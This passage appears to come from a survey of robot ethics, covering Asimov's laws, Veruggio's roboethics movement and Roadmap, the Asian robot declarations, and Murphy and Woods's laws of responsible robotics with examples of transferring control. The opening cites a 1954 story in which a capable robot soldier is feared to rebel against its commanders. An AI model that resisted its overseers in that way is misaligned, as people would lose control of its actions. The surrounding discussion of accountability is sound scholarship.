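An obedient robot soldier with good judgement may be difficult to build. Clarke describes Algis Budrys's story *First to Serve* (1954), in which the Department of Defense suppresses a project to create the perfect robot soldier. Officials fear that a machine independent enough to fight well would rebel in peacetime and refuse to put up with its commanders' foolish decisions.

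Singer's examples rule out the universal protection on which Asimov's fictional society relied, where people can trust any robot they meet because every robot has the laws. Clarke had already noticed that this would require a law against manufacturing robots without the laws. A rule built into the robot's brain could not do this, because the people it needed to restrain would decide whether to install it. Singer's argument does not show that the laws are bad rules, since people may refuse to adopt a good rule because it is inconvenient. Makers of factory robots, who have commercial and legal reasons to prevent injuries, accept limits on speed and force that no army would accept for a missile.

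## Roboethics: ethics for the people who make robots

Roboethics applies to everyone who designs, sells or uses a robot, including the manufacturer who decides what rules it has. The founders of roboethics regarded robots as tools, so they treated moral questions about robots as questions about people.

Suppose a hospital buys a robot that lifts patients out of bed. A machine ethicist would ask how the robot should respond when a patient struggles. A roboethicist would ask whether the manufacturer tested it on frail people, whether the hospital bought it to cut nursing jobs, and who may watch the video from its cameras. The roboethicist's questions would remain even if the robot obeyed the First Law perfectly.

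### From Sanremo to Genoa

The Italian engineer Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. He worked in Genoa, at Italy's National Research Council and at the School of Robotics, where Fiorella Operto was his main collaborator. Others had already begun to connect robotics and ethics. The theologian José Maria Galván had spoken about "technoethics" at a workshop on humanoid robots in Tokyo in 2001. The idea grew out of his work with Paolo Dario, a roboticist in Pisa.

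On 30 and 31 January 2004 the School of Robotics held the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo, together with Dario's laboratory and a theological institute in Rome. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists, anthropologists and roboticists met at Villa Nobel, where Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, spent his last years. The setting suited Veruggio's argument in *The Birth of Roboethics* (2005) that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their work only when dramatic events forced them to, and he wanted roboticists to start sooner.

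According to *Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2010), the symposium produced a proposal for a permanent committee. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society set one up the same year, led by Dario, Ronald Arkin of the United States and Kazuo Tanie of Japan, and the committee ran a workshop in Barcelona in April 2005. The European Robotics Research Network (EURON) then paid for a longer meeting. The organisers planned it for Rome in October 2005, but it took place in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The meeting led to the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, the movement's main document.

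Starting early had a drawback. Much of medical ethics responds to particular abuses. The Nuremberg Code, for example, came out of the trials of Nazi doctors. The Roadmap's contributors thought robotics had not yet had any dramatic cases like this, so they had to guess which problems would matter.

Veruggio defined roboethics as an applied ethics that develops "scientific/cultural/technical tools" which groups with different beliefs can share. The tools are meant to encourage robotics for the benefit of society and individuals, and to help prevent its misuse against humankind. Encouraging robotics is an odd aim for an ethics of robotics, since someone inquiring honestly might conclude that nobody should build a certain robot.

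The founders were open about their interest in roboethics. In the interview *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, Veruggio and Operto discussed why engineers should not leave ethics to others. Veruggio feared that legends about robots would make people suspicious and lead them to obstruct advanced research. He wanted the robotics community to become "the author of its own destiny", with help from philosophers and lawyers. This had the advantage of involving people who knew what robots could do, but their careers also depended on robotics.

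### What roboticists thought of ethics

Not everyone in robotics wanted such a movement. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui listened to the two days of debate in Sanremo and identified three attitudes, which Veruggio recorded:

- Some researchers had no interest in ethics. They saw their work as strictly technical and did not think it gave them any social or moral responsibility.
- Some were interested in short-term questions, which they expressed in terms of "good" and "bad". They thought, for example, that robots should respect social conventions and help elderly people.
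- Some were interested in long-term questions, by which Cerqui meant fairness across the world. They wondered whether rich countries should develop robotics differently so that it would be more useful to poor ones.

Cerqui added that ideas of good and bad are relative, and that those she heard were the current values of industrialised countries. The Roadmap repeats her three attitudes without this warning.

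Her list is an observer's impression of one meeting and includes no numbers. It probably overstates roboticists' interest in ethics, because people who consider ethics irrelevant do not usually travel to a symposium about it. Some of those present still held this view, which suggests that it was common in the laboratories.

### Three meanings of "robot ethics"

People who discuss "robot ethics" often misunderstand one another, because the phrase can refer to the conduct of people or of machines. In the lecture slides *Roboetica*, Veruggio (2015) distinguished three meanings. The questions about the lifting robot in the table are illustrations.

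| Veruggio's term | What it covers | A question about the lifting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Roboethics | The conduct of people who make and use robots | Should the hospital use it to replace nurses? |
| Robot ethics, or machine ethics | The code of conduct that designers build into a robot | How firmly may it hold a patient who struggles? |
| Robot's ethics | The morality of a hypothetical robot with a conscience and free choice | Is the robot to blame if it drops someone? |

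The Three Laws belong to machine ethics, although Andrew, the robot in *The Bicentennial Man*, seems to belong in the last row. Veruggio thought robots could have responsibilities or rights only if they fully understood the consequences of their choices. Existing robots are unaware of the choices their makers have built into them, so he held the makers morally responsible for what the robots do.

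He also held that before designers build a code of conduct into a robot, people must decide what behaviour is acceptable, which is a matter for roboethics. Winfield's team took the same view when it declined to decide on its own which of two people its robot should save.

In 2006 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that a good robot ethics should address three things, namely the ethics built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat robots. Veruggio and his colleagues concentrated on the designers and users.

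### How the Roadmap worked

More than 50 scientists, engineers and scholars contributed to the document, which Veruggio coordinated. The organisers chose participants who had taken part in earlier events on the subject, had a "cross-cultural attitude" and were interested in applied ethics. Each participant prepared a main paper on their own specialism and shorter ones on other topics, some outside it. These criteria were sensible for a productive week, but they excluded the researchers who most needed persuading, those who thought ethics was not their concern.

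The *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) covered only the next ten years, although EURON's technical roadmap covered twenty. Its contributors wanted to discuss developments they could reasonably infer from existing robots, so they considered it premature to examine robots with consciousness, free will, emotions or a sense of dignity. They also set aside whether robots might be slaves or deserve the respect due to human workers. Veruggio later gave a blunter reason, that people should secure human rights for everyone on earth before discussing rights for robots.

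They also set aside the ethics that designers might build into a robot. They knew of work on machine ethics and did not claim it was impossible, but they considered other problems more urgent, such as military robots used against populations that had none, terrorism, and implants that alter the human body.

The Roadmap sorts robots into eight types: humanoids, production systems, household robots and intelligent homes, networked robots, outdoor robots, health-care robots, military robots, and robots for education and entertainment. For each type it describes the technology, lists benefits and problems, and makes recommendations. The types are based on the problems robots would cause in society, so a surgical robot and an artificial limb are in the same category even though they work differently.

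Humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies, are a good example because they combine most of the problems of the other types. The contributors expected them to be useful where a human shape helps, as in caring for old people. They also expected robots that learn from experience to sometimes behave in ways their designers could not predict. The table lists the main technical problems and their proposed remedies.

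| Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| The robot may behave unpredictably | Operators can limit its autonomy when nobody can guarantee correct behaviour |
| A criminal may take control of it | Hardware and software keys |
| Nobody may be able to reconstruct why it acted | A recorder like an aircraft's black box |
| Nobody may know which robot was involved | Identification and serial numbers |
| It holds sensitive information about people | Encryption and passwords |

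Suppose a humanoid robot in a nursing home drops a resident. With these measures in place, an investigator could identify the robot from its number and check its recorder to see what its sensors detected. She could then check whether the staff had removed a limit on its autonomy or the manufacturer had supplied a faulty sensor. The Three Laws would not help her, because they do not cover how to find out what went wrong. But of the measures in the table, only the limit on autonomy might have prevented the fall, and only if somebody had known beforehand that the robot could not be trusted to lift people.

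The contributors had less to offer on nontechnical problems. They feared that people would become attached to humanoids, that children would confuse the real with the artificial, and that somebody would use humanoids to control human beings. In response, they proposed courses to help engineers monitor the long-term effects of their work. They recommended retraining for workers who lost their jobs to industrial robots.

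### Discussion without duties

Even the Roadmap's technical remedies for humanoids were only proposals. It asked standards committees to set up working groups to study whether international rules on these matters could be defined. A manufacturer could ignore the Roadmap in 2006 without breaching any obligation.

The Roadmap could require little of anyone because it offers recommendations. One of its chapters describes the forms that ethical guidance can take, from oaths and recommendations to conventions and laws, and describes a recommendation as "neither legally nor morally binding". The Roadmap's four final recommendations would produce more discussion without giving anyone a specific duty. They are to bring roboethics to the European Group on Ethics, to build a community like that of the bioethics committees, to start a special interest group within EURON, and to promote public discussion.

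Veruggio and Operto (2006) anticipated this criticism in *Roboethics*. They wrote that the Genoa meeting could not issue a declaration of principles because it was not an official committee entitled to do so. They called the Roadmap an "Open Work" and invited parliaments, industry, professional bodies and others to develop it. This is a fair answer, since 50 people selected by the organisers for their interest in ethics had no authority to bind everyone else. But it means the Roadmap should be judged by what other people made of it.

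That is difficult to establish. Veruggio's own list of milestones up to 2015 includes projects, a handbook chapter, a special issue of a magazine, the campaign against killer robots and ISO 13482, a 2014 safety standard for personal care robots. Unlike the Roadmap, the standard binds manufacturers who want to claim compliance with it. But its place on his list does not show that roboethicists brought it about. The German crash tests are much more clearly connected to the standards that followed them. Later authors who wanted something firmer than a list of topics wrote short lists of duties for designers and companies.

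### Was it a reaction against Asimov?

The evidence that roboethics began as a rebellion against the Three Laws is weak. Veruggio's 2005 paper on the birth of roboethics does not mention Asimov. It begins with nuclear physics and genetic engineering, then discusses warnings about intelligent machines from the physicist Joseph Rotblat and the computer scientist Bill Joy. It also quotes J. Storrs Hall, who hoped that robots would become morally better than people.

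Asimov's laws appear a year later. The Roadmap prints all three and the Zeroth Law at the start of its section on roboethics, as does *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, Veruggio's conference paper on the project. Both mistakenly call the short story *Runaround* a novel. The Roadmap calls the laws "farsighted and forewarning", but both documents ask whether they could really become the ethics of robots. They list this question with several others, such as how far designers can go in embodying ethics in a robot, and neither answers it.

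These papers treat Asimov's laws politely and come nowhere near refuting them. None works through the ambiguity of "harm" or the trouble with the inaction clause, as Clarke had done in detail more than ten years earlier. The founders of roboethics had shifted the focus from robots to people, so they did not need to prove the laws wrong.

Veruggio and Operto also left room for something like Asimov's laws in future. They wrote that unless roboethics first took root in society, there would be no basis for building an artificial ethics into robots. On this view, Asimov was wrong to start with rules for robots. People should first agree on their own responsibilities and then, perhaps, work out what to program.

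Veruggio was more impatient with science fiction in general. In the interview with Operto he complained of "the heavy burden of literature and fiction", and said that most people knew about robots only from films in which robots rebel, fall in love or have souls. He compared the roboticist's task to that of eighteenth-century scientists who had to remove magic from the study of electromagnetism. He insisted that roboethics did not involve putting an "ethical chip" in the hardware, a phrase that could describe the brains of Asimov's robots. Asimov had also disliked stories of rebellious machines, but the two men disagreed about whether the ethics belonged in robots or in the people who make them.

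### Declarations in Japan and South Korea

Less than a month after the Sanremo symposium, participants in an international robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration. It is dated 25 February 2004 and contains three statements about "next-generation robots":

1. They will be partners that coexist with human beings.
2. They will assist human beings both physically and psychologically.
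3. They will contribute to a safe and peaceful society.

Like Asimov's laws, the declaration has three numbered sentences with robots as their subject. But the signatories wrote what robots *will* do, not what they must or may not do, and the version in the Roadmap calls the statements "expectations". They did not rank the statements, so they gave no way to choose between them in a conflict. They also called robots partners, which fits poorly with Asimov's law that robots must obey humans. Nothing in the text that Veruggio reproduces credits Asimov, and the three-part form alone does not show that he influenced it.

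The declaration was a forecast, so nobody could break it. Its practical part called for making robots acceptable to the public by setting standards and having public organisations introduce robots first. Like Veruggio, the signatories hoped to make robots both safe and popular. The Roadmap later recommended promoting the "spirit" of the declaration among robotics scientists.

In March 2007, South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy was preparing a Robot Ethics Charter with standards for manufacturers and users. SFScope's *Robot Ethics Charter Expected* (2007) described a five-member drafting team that included futurists and a science-fiction writer, and quoted a BBC report that the charter would prevent humans from abusing robots "and vice versa". The charter therefore seemed likely to cover both machine ethics and the conduct of people, including how they treat robots, which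 the Roadmap had mostly left aside.

Journalists immediately thought of Asimov. The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots* described his laws as the likely model, and The Independent's *Bill of Rights for abused robots* said the code would probably include a version of them. Engadget's *S.Korean robots to get ethics... and a gun* added that the standards would be programmed into the robots. The year before, South Korea had unveiled a sentry robot with a machine gun for eventual use on the border with the North. A literal First Law would have conflicted with that plan because it forbids robots to injure people.

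These reports show what journalists expected, not what the drafters wrote. The ministry's own statement, as SFScope quoted it, referred only to guidelines on "the roles and functions of robots". Even quotations from the draft may be unreliable. SFScope attributed to it a sentence about humanity coexisting with "the first alien intelligence", but Veruggio had published almost the same sentence in 2005. Either the Korean team borrowed from him or somebody confused the two projects. Engadget also wrote of a European "charter" that would reflect the Three Laws. If Engadget meant the Roadmap, it described it poorly.

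The charter did not appear in April 2007, as SFScope expected, or by the end of that year, as the New York Sun expected. A 2008 law on developing and distributing intelligent robots included a commitment to a charter, but Clarke notes on his website that the government never fulfilled it. The text he reproduces is, in his words, a "mock-up" of what a presidential charter might have looked like, so quoting it as South Korean policy is a mistake. Korean researchers were still presenting a revised proposal at a conference in 2019.

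Min Young-gi, a manager at an association of South Korean robot manufacturers, saw the problem at the start. He did not oppose the charter, but said that the industry needed practical guidelines more than a broad, nonbinding declaration. His objection applies equally to Fukuoka and Genoa.

### Whose values?

Veruggio wanted an ethics that most of the world's cultures could share and that governments could turn into international law, but his movement was European in outlook. Dario had called Europe's humanist culture an "experienced and solid base" for dealing with robots. The Roadmap lists many European directives alongside United Nations declarations, and its chapter on intercultural dialogue is largely a directory of organisations. In 2005 Veruggio had hoped for a "Rosetta Stone" of ethical guidelines adjusted to different cultures and faiths, but the Roadmap does not contain one.

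In *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011), the philosopher Rafael Capurro, who founded the International Center for Information Ethics, agreed with Veruggio that roboethics means thinking ethically about robots, not making robots think ethically. He argued for an "intercultural roboethics", which would study how people in different societies perceive robots before anyone tried to write norms for all those societies.

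His main example was Japan. A Japanese think tank had predicted that robots could do the work of 3.5 million people by 2025, and that carers would save more than an hour a day if robots helped with children, old people and housework. People could then spend their time on "more important things". Capurro asked what those things were, and how children and old people would react to being looked after by a machine. An appeal to human dignity, the first principle in the Roadmap's list, does not settle these questions, because one old man may feel that a robot protects his dignity by sparing him from being seen in the bath by a stranger, while another may feel insulted at being left to a machine.

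The same difficulty arises when designers build values into a machine. Capurro quotes his colleague Michael Nagenborg, who asked whether artificial moral agents would follow "universal values" or specifically Western or African ones. A programmer implementing the Three Laws would face this question when deciding what counts as harm.

The founders recognized cultural differences but sometimes described them crudely. The Roadmap contrasts European tales of rebellious automata with Japanese mythology, in which machines are supposedly always friendly. The journal issue that carried Veruggio and Operto's founding paper also contained an article by Stefan Krebs on ethical conflicts between humans and robots in Japanese comics, including *Astro Boy*. Modern comics are a better guide than mythology to what Japanese readers of the time imagined about robots.

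Capurro is a critic who also helped to develop the European approach. Veruggio credits him, Guglielmo Tamburrini and others with a three-stage method for analysing cases such as surgical and military robots. The researcher first assesses the technical risks, then applies shared principles such as liberty and dignity, and finally considers cultural assumptions, including "the way we live in Europe". Stating those assumptions openly is better than hiding them. Someone in Seoul or Lagos could keep the method and replace the last stage, though they might also want to change the principles.

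### What should the robot do?

The founders of roboethics warned that learning robots would behave unpredictably, so designers could not settle every case in advance. This leaves a gap in roboethics, because holding a robot's makers responsible does not determine how the robot should act in a new situation.

Researchers in machine ethics took up this question at about the same time. The organisers of a 2005 symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence said it was time to add "an ethical dimension to at least some machines". One group built programs that gave ethical advice, including MedEthEx, which used machine learning to find a principle for one type of dilemma in medical ethics. MedEthEx had a very narrow range, but it did give an answer when presented with a case.

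Veruggio could reply that people had to decide which answers were acceptable and whether a machine should give them at all. This is true, and it prevents engineers from presenting a moral choice as a technical detail. But people also have to make that decision in enough detail for someone to program it, and the Roadmap provides far less detail than that. For instance, the Roadmap says operators should limit a robot's autonomy when they cannot guarantee "correct" behaviour, but it does not define correct behaviour for any of the eight types of robot.

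The founders were most definite that robots should not decide whether to kill people. In 2006 the Roadmap recommended public debate and critical thinking about military robots, and listed unemotional behaviour that might be "more ethical than humans" among their benefits. In the later interview, Veruggio argued that only human beings can bear moral responsibility, so only they should decide whether other people die. In his 2015 slides he demanded no "licence to kill" for robots. That is a clear rule for governments and weapons makers, and it spares engineers from programming the choice. It does not help the designer of the lifting robot decide what the robot should do if the fire alarm goes off while a patient is halfway out of bed.

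## Murphy and Woods's three laws of responsible robotics

In the summer of 2009, *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published *Beyond Asimov: The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* by Robin Murphy, the rescue roboticist who felt ill when graduate students praised the Three Laws, and David Woods, an automation-safety researcher at Ohio State University. The article gave designers more guidance than the Roadmap had. Like the founders of roboethics, Murphy and Woods held people responsible for what robots do. They also wanted those people to decide what the lifting robot will do by itself, and who will take over from it, before the fire alarm sounds.

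Murphy and Woods proposed three laws to replace Asimov's. One restricts the people who deploy robots, and the other two describe abilities a robot should have.

### Rescue robots and failing automation

Murphy's impatience with Asimov came from fieldwork with rescue robots, which have to work with both their operators and people who may be trapped. Writing for CRASAR, she recalled that the robots moved, communicated and sensed badly, but that the limiting factor was how poorly they suited what operators could perceive and think about in the field. She therefore became an early promoter of research on human-robot interaction, and in 2001 she co-chaired a study of the subject for two American government research funders.

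In a later set of slides, Murphy (2019) described an emergency as a combination of something new, such as an unfamiliar robot, mission or place, and an operator who is less capable than usual. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the responders used an existing robot on a new mission in new surroundings. They were also jet-lagged, stressed and wearing protective equipment, and had to cope with a major secondary earthquake.

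Woods had studied how automation fails. In *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* (2004), Woods, Tittle and colleagues argued that developers underestimate how much their machines will need to coordinate with human team members. They described such machines as brittle, literal-minded and much worse than people at coordinating.

The article grew out of Woods's annoyance with *Moral Machines* (2009), a book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen about teaching robots right from wrong. He texted Murphy to stop whatever she was doing and read it. She thought the book made a strong, though unintentional, case that Asimov would get sued if he were a robot manufacturer. She drafted some alternative laws one Saturday morning, and Woods supplied examples of automation failing and, she said, much better prose.

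Murphy insisted on three laws that matched Asimov's, to make a point. Woods thought that anyone who really wanted laws should start afresh, and Murphy agreed. In the article, they presented the laws as a way to provoke debate about accountability and to direct research, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not writing a complete code. Matching Asimov caused some problems, though, because two of the three laws still have "a robot" as their subject.

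### Functional and operational morality

Murphy and Woods took the terms "functional morality" and "operational morality" from *Moral Machines*. They used functional morality to mean the assumption that a robot has enough agency and understanding to make moral decisions, and they thought Asimov's laws depended on it. Operational morality traces what a robot does, or fails to do, to the decisions and investments of the people who invent, make, commission, deploy and handle it.

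Wallach used the terms differently. He told Yale Scientific that technologies vary in their autonomy and in their sensitivity to morally relevant facts. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat can sense the temperature and turn on a furnace. A simple care robot has operational morality, because its designers can foresee that a patient might refuse her medicine and program a response. A machine has functional morality when it can make a moral judgement without direct instructions. *From Asimov’s laws to real world challenges* describes these as stages, with functional morality becoming necessary once designers can no longer anticipate every situation.

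Murphy and Woods treat operational morality as permanent. Suppose a more advanced care robot decides for itself to stop reminding a patient about her medicine, and she becomes ill. On Wallach's scale, the robot has moved towards functional morality, but Murphy and Woods would still ask who put it on the ward with the freedom to make that decision and who was supposed to be checking on it.

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, had already argued that holding engineers responsible is not enough. Hundreds of engineers may work on a machine, and perhaps none of them understands how its parts will behave together in a new situation. A machine that does not recognise the harm it causes may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but this does not protect the victim. They concluded that autonomous machines must be able to recognise harmful consequences and choose their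 actions accordingly.

This is a good argument for building more perceptive robots, but it doesn't weaken Murphy and Woods's claim about responsibility. A company that can't predict what its robot will do has still chosen to sell it. Allen and his co-authors also left aside whether machines could be genuine moral agents and asked only how to make them act as if they were. The two sides were therefore closer than Woods's reaction to the book suggests. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) questioned the project itself in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, which examined the usual reasons for it, including preventing harm and winning public trust.

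### Asimov's laws and the robots of 2009

Murphy and Woods called the First Law an anachronism because armed forces were already putting weapons on robots, which is also Singer's main argument. They also argued that even a peaceful robot could not follow the law, because no robot could infallibly recognise people, perceive their intentions or reliably interpret a scene in context. Commercial systems still had trouble recognising the face of someone standing in a fixed position, and many robots that "recognised" people were detecting heat or movement.

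Murphy and Woods's main objection is that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety. In law, a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does, so the objection would apply even to a robot with perfect eyesight. CRASAR has noted one such case, in which a Swedish company was fined after its robot injured a worker.

Murphy and Woods also saw accountability as a social relationship. People make decisions knowing that others may demand an explanation, and that a poor explanation will have consequences. A robot would have to take part in this exchange to count as a moral agent, and better sensors would not make that possible.

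Murphy and Woods predicted that after an accident people would see the robot as a device and look for whoever had set it up wrongly or failed to stop it. This may be too simple, because Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, report that people make different moral judgements of humans, AI systems and the systems' designers. People may therefore not judge a designer as they would judge someone who had done the same thing in person. Murphy and Woods also warned that the search for a culprit can go wrong, because manufacturers often blame human error even when the machine was operating by itself.

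Murphy and Woods objected to the Second Law because Asimov's robots had to understand spoken orders. Computers in 2009 could turn speech into words fairly consistently and handle well-structured tasks, but could not follow an open-ended conversation. People also give instructions through gestures and facial expressions, and experienced teams develop signals that outsiders would miss.

Murphy and Woods thought the Second Law's idea that robots should take notice of people was worth keeping. They asked whether a robot in a hospital corridor should only avoid hitting someone, or should also say "excuse me" or nod its camera. Asimov's law doesn't cover this case, because the person in the corridor has not given an order.

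Murphy and Woods found less fault with the Third Law than with the other two, but they complained that manufacturers did too little to follow it. The inexpensive Roomba vacuum cleaner could detect stairs, while many expensive robots could not fully protect themselves. Designers of military and bomb-disposal robots often left all safety decisions to a remote operator, who might be tired and had to work with a poor display and a time delay.

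Suppose a robot is moving at half a metre per second towards a drop one metre away. The picture takes half a second to reach the operator, she needs a second to react, and her command takes another half-second to arrive. In those two seconds the robot travels 0.5 × 2 = 1 metre, so it is at the edge by the time it receives the order to stop.

Engineers had known how to prevent this since the 1960s. With "guarded motion", a person drives the robot, but its software blocks dangerous moves unless the person explicitly orders them. Few manufacturers used it. Murphy and Woods thought the most likely reason was the cost of extra sensors, which customers were unwilling to pay because they were far too confident that nothing unusual would happen.

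### The replacement laws

The table summarises both sets of laws.

| Subject | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A robot must not injure people or let them come to harm | People may deploy a robot only if they and the robot, as a working system, meet the highest legal and professional standards |
| Dealing with people | A robot must obey people unless this breaks the First Law | A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles |
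| Survival | A robot must protect itself unless this breaks the other laws | A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and consistently with the other laws |

The law on deployment covers the operator, the training and the procedures as well as the machine. Murphy and Woods praised the makers of medical devices, who had researched how robots sense the pressure of a scalpel and analysed how each device might fail. They were much more critical of mobile robotics, and wrote that some research groups had come to prefer "forgiveness" to "permission". In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to drive a car autonomously from Pittsburgh to San Diego without all the necessary permissions, and had to stop in Kansas.

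Under this law, designers begin with safety and add the interesting hardware and software afterwards. A robot should carry a recorder, as the Roadmap had also proposed. Its team should have a formal safety plan and checklists for emergencies. Radio signals will sometimes fail, so a robot should have a built-in response, such as "return to home if signal lost". Murphy and Woods did not accept unpredictability as an excuse, because designers can be certain that disturbances will occur even if they cannot foresee a particular one.

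The law on roles replaces Asimov's single chain of command. A robot might ignore a hacker, or tell someone who lacks authority to have a superior confirm the request. The law goes further than giving the owner a password, because it also covers how the robot responds to people who have no right to command it. A hospital patient might not be able to send a delivery robot to another ward, but the robot should still respond politely if he is in its way.

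Ohio State University's press release *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) described a more modest version of the law, in which robots respond to an appropriate set of orders from a limited number of people. Engineers could have built such robots at the time. In their article, Murphy and Woods call for a robot that can identify people's roles and read social cues, which they admitted would need significant research. They had criticised Asimov for assuming that robots could recognise human beings, yet their own law requires a robot to tell a nurse from a visitor. Badges or logins would help, but they can be stolen.

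The law on control deals with a robot that must sometimes act before anyone can instruct it. Woods gave the example of a robot that should normally refuse to drive off a ledge, but must let a person take control if they have a good reason to send it over. Designers should identify such situations in advance and make the transfer of control part of each person's role. Murphy and Woods called an unplanned transfer "bumpy", such as when a machine suddenly gives control to someone who has not been following what it was doing. Bumpy transfers are known to contribute to failures in automated systems.

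Murphy and Woods's law does not require control to always pass to the human, which conflicts with the popular idea that a person should always have the last word. They pointed out that some aircraft do not let the pilot override certain automatic commands that keep the plane within safe limits, because there is too little time to react. Designers therefore have to decide, for each type of situation, whether the person or the machine is better placed to act.

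Allen and colleagues described an everyday transfer of control, although they used it to show that machines already make decisions affecting people's lives. Allen drove from Texas almost to the Pacific before trying a particular credit card at a petrol station. A computer flagged his account because the card was suddenly in use nearly 2,000 miles from home, with no purchases on the way. He phoned the company, and an employee listened to his story and removed the flag. The transfer worked because he could reach somebody with the authority to overrule the computer and enough time to understand the problem, but there may be no such person, and too little time, when a robot is at a ledge.

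### A rescue robot loses its radio link

Suppose a fire service sends a tracked robot into a collapsed building. Its operator, Maria, has just ordered it forward when the radio link fails. There is a drop ahead, and a trapped man beyond it can hear the robot's motors.

Asimov's laws place no duty on the fire service or the manufacturer, so a robot that followed them would have to deal with this by itself. The inaction clause would require it to work out whether the shape in the dust was a person, whether he was in danger, and whether it could help him more by staying or by going for help. If it failed to recognise him as a person, Maria's last order would still apply, and the robot would drive over the edge because obedience ranks above self-preservation.

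Under Murphy and Woods's laws, several people share the work, and they do much of it before the robot enters the building. The table shows one reasonable way to apply the laws.

| When | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Manufacturer | Fit a recorder, a sensor that detects drops, and a choice of responses to a lost signal |
| Before the mission | Fire service | Choose the response, train Maria and write an emergency plan |
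| While the link is down | Robot | Stop before the drop, tell anyone nearby that it has lost contact, and accept simple commands from a firefighter on the spot |
| When the link returns | Robot and Maria | Show her where it is and what it has done, then wait until she confirms that she is in control |
| Afterwards | Fire service and manufacturer | Study the recording and correct whatever went wrong |

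The transfer is smooth because the robot waits for confirmation. Maria may still be pushing the joystick forward when the signal returns, and a robot that obeyed at once would lurch towards the edge.

Returning home, which Murphy and Woods suggested for a lost signal, might be a mistake here because the robot would take its microphone away from the trapped man, and its tracks might bring down more rubble. Staying put might be a mistake for a drone, which can hover only as long as its battery lasts. Murphy and Woods's laws require somebody with training and time to choose a response before the mission, though they do not determine which response is right. If the fire service never chose one, an investigator would therefore know whom to ask.

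### Reception

Murphy announced on 3 August 2009 that the article was in print and that "the hate mail has started". She did not quote any of it, so the complaints are unknown. She named several colleagues who had helped and asked readers who hated the paper not to yell at them.

The response was friendlier on Moral Machines, a blog with the same title as the book that had provoked the article. Its post *Beyond Asimov* (2009), published on 19 August, linked to the full text and reported the article's conclusions without rebutting them.

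Seven years later, Vanderelst and Winfield cited the article among several proposals for guiding robotics and noted that none had yet produced a binding code of conduct. They agreed with its main claim, writing that robots are tools and that responsibility for their behaviour must always lie with humans.

The IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) made a more damaging criticism, that the alternative laws share Asimov's assumption that a robot can make moral decisions. It argued that such decisions depend on how humans and machines rely on each other. This seems to misdescribe Murphy and Woods's intentions, since they had accused Asimov of making that assumption, and Woods had been writing about coordination between people and machines for years.

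The criticism is fairer when applied to Murphy and Woods's wording. "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles" doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. If a hospital lists the roles and responses in advance, the robot only has to apply the list. But if a doctor tells the robot to bring a drug to a bed and the patient tells it to go away, the robot has to decide whose role matters more, unless somebody has foreseen the conflict. Murphy and Woods could have avoided this problem by making the designer the subject of the sentence, but the law would then have lost the symmetry with Asimov's that Murphy wanted.

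Murphy and Woods also hoped that roboticists would resist public pressure to discuss robots in Asimov's terms, but there is little sign that they did. In 2021 Christoph Bartneck said on the HRI Podcast that journalists and policymakers still often responded to questions about machine ethics by saying that Asimov had already solved the problem. Woods may have foreseen this difficulty in 2009, when he said with a laugh that the new laws were more realistic than Asimov's and therefore a little more boring.

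### What has dated since 2009

The most dated claim in Murphy and Woods's article is that machines could not yet take part in open-ended conversation, which chatbots now do every day. Researchers now give Asimov's laws to language models in ordinary English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes them among its rule texts for robots, and *Emergent Alignment* (2026) instructs a model to judge whether an answer complies with them. A robot with such a model may or may not act safely, but machines' inability to understand sentences is no longer a reason to dismiss the Second Law.

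Murphy and Woods's claim about vision is less dated, because it used the word "infallibly". Cameras and software recognise people far better than they did in 2009, but a system that misses one person in a million still fails that test. The test was too strict, since no lifeguard or driver could pass it either. Their more useful point was that a robot may not detect when its model of the world is wrong, and a better camera does not necessarily solve that.

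The complaint about lost signals is also out of date for some machines. Many consumer drones now return to their starting point when they lose contact, so manufacturers evidently found an affordable way to provide this protection.

Better technology does not change the argument about accountability. A robot that can discuss philosophy is still a product unless legislators decide otherwise. Murphy and Woods acknowledged this possibility by comparing robots to corporations, which the law treats as persons for some purposes. People and robots also still need to coordinate. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) uses a disaster-robotics case to help designers work out, before they build anything, how much coordination a human–robot team will need.

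Better language may even make the law on control more important. An operator is likely to pay less attention to a robot that talks sensibly and rarely needs help, and so will be less prepared when it does need help. Murphy and Woods described a similar irony, that a more autonomous robot has to coordinate with people in more sophisticated ways.

### "Highest" standards

The law on deployment works best where standards already exist. A manufacturer of surgical robots can look up the rules for medical devices, and a drone operator can ask the aviation authority, but the builder of a new kind of robot may find no rules that apply. For example, the safety standard for personal care robots did not appear until 2014, so in 2009 a company with a robot for bathing elderly people could not have followed it.

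Murphy and Woods suggested that developers imagine what a group of IEEE experts would write about their robot's safety and their professionalism after an accident. They also recommended borrowing methods from aerospace, medicine and chemical manufacturing. A team can therefore write checklists, appoint a safety officer and fit a recorder without waiting for a standard for its particular robot. The designer of a bathing robot would still need to know how hard it may grip someone's arm, which these measures don't establish.

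Later guidance has filled some of the gap, but it is long. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes *Ethically Aligned Design*, which the IEEE's standards association developed over three years from 2016, as both a manifesto and a roadmap. The IEEE document contains eight general principles and more than 150 issues and recommendations. A conscientious company would learn from it, but could hardly tell from such a document whether it had reached the "highest" standard.

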